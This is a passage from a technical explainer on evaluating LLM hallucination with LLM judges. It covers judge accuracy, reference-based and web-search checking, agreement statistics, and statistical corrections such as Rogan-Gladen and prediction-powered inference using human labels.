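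FaithJudge also ranked the ten models more accurately than the older leaderboard, which uses a small specialised detector. With all three kinds of hallucination counted, FaithJudge's ranking differed from the human ranking on six of the 45 pairs of models, while the older leaderboard's differed on 16.

The drawback is that people must first annotate several summaries of every article. Measuring knowledge faithfulness this way would require a set of human-scored answers to each question, which is practical for a fixed benchmark but not for new questions.

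#### What 84% means for a rate

A judge with 84% balanced accuracy can still give a misleading hallucination rate. FaithJudge flagged 322 of 396 hallucinated summaries (81%) and 27 of 203 clean ones (13%), which gives a hallucination rate of 58% when the true rate was 66%.

The error would go the other way for a model that rarely hallucinates. If 5% of its summaries were hallucinated and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the judge would correctly flag 4% of all summaries and wrongly flag another 13%. The reported rate would be about 17%, more than three times the true one. False alarms should be rarer on easier text, but they still matter more as models improve, because there are more clean answers to flag. Researchers can use human labels to correct the reported rate.

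#### Overlapping scores

Judges that give graded scores have a similar problem, since good and bad outputs can get the same score. Lakara and colleagues tested their measure on 836 summaries with human labels. The average score still reflected those labels, at 0.81 for the 185 hallucinated summaries and 0.97 for the 651 clean ones.

Individual scores are less reliable. Some hallucinated summaries scored a perfect 1.00, and some clean ones scored as low as 0.50. At least three quarters of the hallucinated summaries scored 0.88 or less, and at least three quarters of the clean ones scored 1.00. The paper's cutoff of 0.9 would therefore catch most of the hallucinated summaries. But clean summaries outnumber hallucinated ones by more than three to one, so wrongly flagging even a modest share of them would add many summaries to the count.

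#### Answers with planted errors

In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) tested factual accuracy rather than source faithfulness. They took 100 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a correct answer of several sentences. A language model paraphrased each answer and then produced four altered versions with progressively more factual errors, giving 500 answers in a known order. The judges saw the correct answer as a reference.

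Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings match, and it is −1 if a judge's scores fall every time the number of errors rises. Six open models acting as judges got between −0.70 and −0.86. Systems that split the answers into claims and checked each one got between −0.94 and −0.96. Llama 3.3 70B got −0.86 as a judge and −0.94 when it split the answers for a claim-checking system, so the choice of model doesn't explain the whole difference.

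The test may favour claim checking, however, because the researchers varied the share of details that are correct, which is roughly what a claim-checking system calculates. In one example, the question is which country the United States won its independence from. The first three altered answers get dates and other details wrong but still refer to British rule, and only the last one changes this to Spanish rule. A judge that scores mainly on the answer to the question could reasonably give the first three similar scores.

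An evaluator has to make the same choice when writing a rubric. The example rubric for knowledge faithfulness gives more weight to the main answer, so its scores probably won't fall steadily as the number of errors rises. Counting false claims is a better way to measure how many a model makes.

### Judges with and without references

All the judges in these tests had a text to check against. A judge without one has to rely on its own knowledge, so it tends to miss the errors it would make itself.

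Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. The judge has no reference answers and would itself get 15 of the questions wrong. On ten of those 15, it would give the same wrong answer as the model, so it accepts the model's answer. On the other five, the model is right, but the judge marks it wrong. The judge also catches the model's ten remaining errors, so it flags 15 answers in total. Its reported error rate of 15% looks fairly close to the true 20%, but it missed half of the errors, and a third of the answers it flagged are correct.

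The result gets worse as the judge and the model share more errors, and language models often share errors. If they shared all 15 of the judge's errors, the judge would report an error rate of only 5%. A stronger judge helps because it makes fewer errors, but it can still fail on difficult or obscure questions, where a check is most useful.

Experiments support this explanation. Zhang's judges were much less accurate without a reference. Gharsallah and colleagues also describe a 2024 study by Sumanth Doddapaneni and colleagues, who planted errors in 2,400 answers. On average, the judges missed the drop in quality in more than half of the cases, and they did better with a reference.

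These failures are a reason to give judges references rather than to stop using judges. With a reference, the judge only has to compare two texts, which is much easier than knowing the answer. The score estimates factual accuracy if the reference is a verified answer, and knowledge faithfulness if it is a record of the model's beliefs. An evaluator who needs both estimates can score the same answers twice, once against each reference.

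#### Searching for evidence

Long, open-ended answers contain many claims that have no prepared reference. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) lets the judge search the web for evidence instead. It asks models difficult questions about law, medicine, research and programming, with follow-up questions in the same conversation, and requires them to cite sources for their factual claims.

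Outside programming, the judging system extracts individual claims, searches for the cited sources and reads the relevant passages, including in PDF files. It then decides whether each source exists and supports the claim. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced the SimpleQA benchmark but claimed that the benchmark covered time-sensitive knowledge, when its questions must have answers that don't change over time. A judge that checked only whether the paper existed would have missed the mistake.

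Two people checked about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The table shows how often they agreed with each other and how often three automatic judges agreed with their joint verdict.

| Comparison | Does the source exist? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One person and the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| The study's judge | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
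| SAFE, an older system that reads only search snippets | 94.0% | 81.8% |

All three judges are close to human agreement on whether a source exists. The study's judge leads SAFE by six percentage points on whether the source supports the claim, or only about seven claims. The sample is too small to show that reading the full text explains the lead. The study shows that judges with web access can work well, but it can't show how much searching adds because it has no judge without web access.

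Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of about 30% even with web search, and about 60% without it. This rate is the share of checked claims that failed either test. A true claim with an invented citation counts as a hallucination, so the share of false claims could be lower than the hallucination rate.

### Counting wrong guesses

Short factual questions with verified answers allow a more direct measurement. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, ask models 6,000 such questions on 42 topics, without documents or search, and tell them that it is better not to answer than to answer wrongly. A grading model compares each reply with the verified answer and puts it in one of four categories. For example, one question asks for the energy content of a type of coke, for which the correct figure is 24.8:

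| Category | Example reply |
|---|---|
| Correct (*c*) | "24.8" |
| Partially correct (*p*) | "25" |
| Incorrect (*i*) | "28.0" |
| Not attempted (*a*) | The model says that it isn't certain |

Unlike the levels of a five-point scale, these categories don't need equal spacing, because the evaluator only counts them. The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions that the model didn't answer correctly:

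$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

This measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't give the right answer. It isn't a plain error rate, because it leaves out all the correct answers. Multiplying it by the share of questions that the model didn't get right gives the share of all questions that it answered wrongly. The results from the benchmark's launch in November 2025 show the difference:

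| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate was less than a third of GPT-5's, mainly because it declined to answer much more often. When they did answer, both models were wrong about half the time. Haiku's lower rate is an advantage for someone who can look up the unanswered questions elsewhere, but it doesn't make Haiku's individual answers more trustworthy.

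A model with a higher hallucination rate can give fewer false answers, because the number of false answers also depends on accuracy. A model with 70% accuracy and a 60% hallucination rate answers 18% of all questions wrongly, while one with 55% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate answers 22.5% wrongly.

The hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 30 wrongly, and declines the other 30. Its rate is 30 out of the 60 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 50%. If it later answers 20 of the declined questions correctly, it still gives 30 wrong answers, but its rate becomes 30 out of 40, or 75%.

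Jackson and colleagues tested candidate questions on leading models to make sure that the final set was difficult. The share of wrong answers on this set is therefore likely to be much higher than in everyday use, where many questions are easier and models can often search the web.

The benchmark also can't distinguish Model X's problem from Model Y's. Neither model ever declines to answer, so every question they don't answer correctly gets a wrong answer, and both have a hallucination rate of 100%. Their accuracies of 80% and 90% show that Y is right more often, but only a record of what each model believes can show that X needs better knowledge and Y needs to report its knowledge more reliably.

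## Checking and correcting the scores with human labels

An RMSE computed from judge scores doesn't show how often the judge was wrong. Evaluators can estimate this by having people label a sample of the same answers, and they can also use those labels to correct the RMSE.

### Designing the validation study

For knowledge faithfulness, a validation study has five steps:

1. Sort the answers into groups, for example by rated model and judge score, and draw answers at random from each group. A simple random sample of a good model's answers would contain few low scores.
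2. Hide the model names and the judge's scores from the people who label the answers.
3. Have them label knowledge faithfulness and factual truth separately. For the first task they see the record of the model's knowledge, and for the second they see a verified answer. Someone who has just learned that "1878" is false might mark it down even though it matches the record.
4. Have at least two people label each answer independently before they discuss their differences. If they often disagree, the rubric is probably unclear.
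5. Use one part of the labelled sample to improve the rubric. Then freeze the rubric and measure the judge's agreement with people on the other part.

When evaluators sample answers by group, some labels count for more than others. Suppose the judge gave a 5 to 900 of 1,000 answers and a lower score to the other 100, and people label 50 from each group. Each label then represents 18 answers in the first group and two in the second. If one of the 50 answers with a 5 is a flat contradiction, the judge has probably missed about 18 such answers. Evaluators should therefore not use nearly all their labels on answers with low scores.

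Factual truth is often easier to label than knowledge faithfulness. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five people checked 100 answers to TriviaQA questions, and their labels agreed with GPT-5-mini's verdicts 99% of the time. That result supports using GPT-5-mini to count wrong answers to short quiz questions, but it doesn't show whether the model can rate knowledge faithfulness.

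### A worked case with five judges

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, the September 2026 study, follows most of these steps. Nine open models turned short lists of facts into sentences. Some lists were true, some were false because the researchers had swapped names or dates, and some described invented people and places. Judges then rated from 1 to 5 how faithfully each sentence followed its list. These ratings measure source faithfulness, but the judge's task resembles the one in the recipe because the judge has to accept a text as the reference even when it is false.

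Four of the researchers labelled 540 outputs without seeing the model names or the judge's initial scores. They balanced the sample by type of input, language and model size. They also wanted equal numbers of low, middle and high scores, but the larger models rarely scored a 1, so only 66 outputs came from the lowest group. They tuned the judge's prompt on this sample, using DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, and then labelled another 108 outputs to test the prompt.

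| Judge | Weighted kappa, 540 tuning items | Exact agreement, tuning | Weighted kappa, 108 held-out items | Exact agreement, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning effort | 0.776 | 67.6% | 0.755 | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 0.744 | 66.7% | 0.739 | 69.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 65.7% | 0.711 | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low effort | 0.700 | 65.4% | 0.750 | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.555 | 54.8% | 0.350 | 48.1% |

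Claude had the highest kappa on both samples but was too expensive to run on the full set of more than 100,000 outputs, so the researchers chose Kimi. They attribute DeepSeek's drop to the prompt overfitting the outputs used to tune it. This is plausible, but 108 items are too few to be sure, and the fall in exact agreement could be due to chance. The researchers had also used DeepSeek's early scores to select the samples, which may have overrepresented its mistakes. Each output has only one final human label, so it isn't clear how close the best judges came to the level of agreement between two people.

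The choice of judge changed the size of the study's main result. Kimi scored sentences based on false facts 0.049 points lower than those based on true ones, while DeepSeek scored them 0.177 points lower. With DeepSeek alone, the researchers would have had much stronger evidence that models resist false facts.

They also tried telling the judge whether each list was true, false or invented. DeepSeek's average score rose by 0.148 points and its kappa fell from 0.592 to 0.499, a larger change than when they repeated the original prompt. Kimi's scores hardly changed. Judging knowledge faithfulness likewise doesn't require knowing whether the record is true, so the evaluator should leave that out of the prompt.

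### What the agreement figures reveal and miss

No single measure of agreement shows every kind of fault in a judge. Suppose people score 100 answers and give eighty 5s, ten 3s and ten 1s, so the RMSE from the top score of 5 is 1.41. The table compares three imaginary judges with these human scores. As in the study above, the weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of its size.

| Judge | Exact agreement | Weighted kappa | Krippendorff's alpha (ordinal) | Rank correlation | RMSE from the top score |
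|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every answer a 5 | 80% | 0.00 | −0.11 | Undefined | 0.00 |
| Scores one level too low, except that a 1 stays a 1 | 10% | 0.74 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.82 |
| Gives a 5 to half of the answers that deserve a 1 | 95% | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 1.10 |

Exact agreement makes the first judge look good, although that judge never finds a fault.

Weighted kappa reveals the first judge's faults but is nearly the same for the other two, even though their faults have opposite effects on the RMSE. One judge makes the rated model look worse than it is, and the other makes it look better by missing half of its severe contradictions.

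Krippendorff's alpha can handle more than two raters and missing ratings. Its ordinal form gives more weight to disagreements between common scores, so it strongly penalises the second judge for scoring 5s as 4s. The third judge gets 0.79 because its five mistakes affect few ratings.

Rank correlation ignores severity, so the second judge has a perfect correlation. Ranking the answers correctly may be enough to pick out the worst ones, but not to calculate an RMSE.

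The most informative result is a table that counts how often each combination of human and judge scores occurs. On a five-point scale, it has 25 cells. Readers can use it to calculate all of these figures and to see whether the judge fails to give the lowest scores when humans do.

#### Easy contrasts

Agreement also depends on how varied the answers are. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) took questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit and had five small models answer 1,000 each. Three judges scored from 1 to 5 how faithfully each answer reflected the replies that people had posted. They also scored deliberate mismatches, in which the answer belonged to a different question.

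Krippendorff's alpha for faithfulness was 0.853, above the usual 0.80 threshold for reliable measurement. But half of the 10,000 items were mismatches, such as an answer about breakfast paired with a discussion of video games. Raters can easily agree on these, which probably raised alpha. The mismatches averaged between 1.11 and 1.18, while the real answers averaged between 2.85 and 3.20.

Suppose two judges have a weighted kappa of 0.50 on real answers, and each judge's scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. Adding an equal number of mismatches that both judges always score as 1 raises the overall kappa to 0.83, although the judges agree no better on the real answers.

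Krishnappa and colleagues prefer the pooled figure because alpha can be low when all the scores fall in a narrow range, even if the raters mostly agree. That is fair, but people who compare models need to know how well judges agree on real answers. In *RECOM*, the largest difference between any two models' faithfulness scores was 0.10 to 0.16 standard deviations, depending on the judge. The models may have been equally good. Alpha also measures agreement between judges, which could all make the same mistakes, and the researchers had not yet compared the scores with human ratings.

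#### Fifty rescored answers

In *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly edited prompts to make a model hallucinate and kept the response that the judge scored as most severe. An expert then rescored 50 of these responses on the judge's scale from 0 to 100. The median difference between the expert's and judge's scores was 4 points, and the two scores were within 10 points of each other for 45 of the 50 responses. Their rank correlation was 0.68.

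These figures look good, but a sample of 50 leaves a lot of uncertainty. The approximate 95% interval for the rank correlation is 0.50 to 0.81, and the share of scores within 10 points could be from 79% to 96%. The judge gave 41 of the 50 responses at least 80 points. The expert agreed that 35 of those deserved at least 80, which supports the judge's high scores. Only nine responses scored lower, too few to show how often the judge misses hallucinations or how it scores ordinary answers.

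### Correcting a hallucination rate

If the evaluator counts each answer as either hallucinated or clean, two properties of the judge determine the correction. Sensitivity is the share of hallucinated answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of clean answers that it accepts. The flagged answers are a mixture of real hallucinations and false alarms:

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true rate}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

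Solving for the true rate gives:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judges. Suppose the judge flags 20% of 1,000 answers and has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The corrected rate is (0.2 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.1 / 0.7, or 14.3%. This means about 143 answers are hallucinated, and the judge flags 114 of them and wrongly flags 86 of the other 857.

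The formula assumes that the human labels are correct and that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the labelled answers as on the rest. The two sets can have different hallucination rates, so the labelled set can contain many hallucinations. If the observed rate is lower than the false alarm rate, the formula gives a negative result, which means the estimates are too imprecise or an assumption is wrong.

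The corrected rate is also less certain than it looks, because sensitivity and specificity are estimates. If they are estimated from 100 hallucinated and 100 clean answers, the interval that Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend runs from about 5% to 22%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, since most answers are clean. Lee, Zeng and colleagues also provide a rule for dividing the labels, which in this case gives nearly three clean answers for every hallucinated one.

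Labelling 200 randomly chosen answers and ignoring the judge would give a narrower interval, about 5 points either way. The researchers also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses. For every judge, human labels alone gave a more precise estimate than the same number of labels used to correct the judge. The correction is more useful when the judge is very accurate or when the evaluator can reuse the labels for later batches of answers.

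### Correcting an RMSE

Prediction-powered inference can correct averages of graded scores as well as rates. It starts with the judge's average over all the answers, then adds the average difference between human and judge results in a labelled sample. For an RMSE, the evaluator corrects the mean squared shortfall first and takes the root afterwards. With *N* judged answers, of which people have labelled *n*, the formula is:

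$$\text{corrected mean} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(5-s_i)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[(5-h_j)^2-(5-s_j)^2\right]$$

Suppose the judge's scores give a mean squared shortfall of 1.00 over 1,000 answers. On 100 labelled answers, the mean squared shortfall is 1.30 with the human scores and 0.94 with the judge's. Adding the difference of 0.36 to the mean for the 1,000 answers gives 1.36, so the RMSE rises from 1.00 to 1.17.

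The correction has to use the difference between squared shortfalls, not the difference between scores. If people give an answer a 1 and the judge gives it a 4, the scores differ by 3 but the squared shortfalls differ by 15. One such answer among 100 raises the corrected mean squared shortfall by 0.15, so the correction can be very uncertain. If the differences in the example have a standard deviation of 2.5, the interval for the RMSE is roughly 0.9 to 1.4.

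The method assumes that people label a random sample of the answers being evaluated. If the sample is stratified, each label needs the right weight. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions also assume that earlier results don't influence which items people label next. Because the method treats the human scores as correct, random errors in them inflate the corrected RMSE, just as a judge's random errors inflate the raw RMSE.

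*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) argues that evaluators should make this correction even when agreement is high. In simulations with biased judges, statistical tests on raw scores from 1 to 5 produced false positives most often when weighted kappa was around 0.80 to 0.90. This is probably because even a small bias looks statistically significant when a judge's scores contain little random error.

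A constructed example in the paper shows how the correction can change a conclusion. A student adds rules for plain writing to a program that gives feedback on practice interviews, and a judge scores the feedback out of 25. The judge gives longer texts higher scores, and the new rules make the feedback shorter. Its scores show almost no difference between the two versions (−0.08 points). The student labels 15 items for each version, and the agreement between these labels and the judge's scores looks high, at 0.83. The corrected difference is 1.43 points in favour of plain writing, close to the 1.5 points built into the data.

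How much the judge adds depends on the correlation *ρ* between its results and the human ones. Arawjo gives a formula for the number of human labels that would be equally informative without a judge:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)}$$

With 100 human labels, 1,000 answers and a *ρ*² of 0.5, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 182 human labels alone. For an RMSE, *ρ* should be the correlation between the squared shortfalls in the human and judge scores. Arawjo recommends a *ρ*² of at least 0.4 and at least 30 labels for each condition, and advises using the human labels alone if *ρ*² is below 0.2. Thirty labels are too few for an RMSE that depends on rare failures, because a sample that small can easily miss all of them.

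### When the judge's errors differ between models

Applying the same correction to every model can make a comparison worse if the judge's error rates differ between models. Suppose two models both hallucinate in 14.3% of their answers. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 for both, but a specificity of 0.9 for the first and 0.8 for the second, whose style causes more false alarms. It flags 20% of the first model's answers and 28.6% of the second's. If the evaluator uses the first model's specificity for both, the corrected rates are 14.3% and 26.5%. The correction widens the false gap from 8.6 points to 12.2 because it divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0.7 here. Self-preference can cause the same problem by making a judge overlook more of its own mistakes.

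*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an extreme case with biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows what the evaluator would have concluded with Mistral Large as the judge. PPI++ is a version of prediction-powered inference that gives the judge's scores less weight when they are less informative.

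| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rate correction, shared by both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rate correction, separate for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate for each model | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction put the wrong model ahead by 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's, barely better than guessing. Separate rate corrections avoided a statistically significant result in the wrong direction but were too imprecise to use. PPI++ identified the better model but overstated its lead, and its interval excluded the true value.

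Fiedler recommends reporting this measure of judge quality for each model, along with the difference between models. A shared correction can mislead even when this difference is small. On mathematics questions, the models were almost equally accurate and the judge's quality did not differ clearly between them, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind. The safest approach is to label a random sample of every model's answers. PPI++ is usually the better way to use those labels, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found it more precise than the rate correction for yes-or-no verdicts.

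A judge's errors can also differ between types of question. In the study of disbelieved inputs, Kimi's scores were 0.35 points higher than the human scores for true inputs but only 0.16 points higher for false ones. This 0.19-point difference is almost four times the penalty for false inputs in Kimi's scores. Correcting for it would turn the penalty into a small advantage. However, the labelled sample contained an unusually large share of difficult outputs, so the correction may not suit the full set.

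### What to report

Arawjo and Fiedler both provide checklists for evaluations that use judges. For an RMSE of knowledge faithfulness, readers need at least:

- a statement that the score measures agreement with the model's own knowledge, and that the RMSE is measured from the top of a stated scale;
- the method for establishing that knowledge, including the number of attempts, the threshold and the number of questions left out;
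- the judge's exact version, settings and full prompt, including the score for "I don't know";
- the number of answers at each score, for each model;
- the factual error rate on the same answers, with its counting rule;
- the number of human labels, how the evaluator chose the answers, how well the people agreed with each other, and a table of human against judge scores for each model;
- the raw and corrected RMSE, the correction method, and a confidence interval that covers uncertainty in both the answers and the labels.
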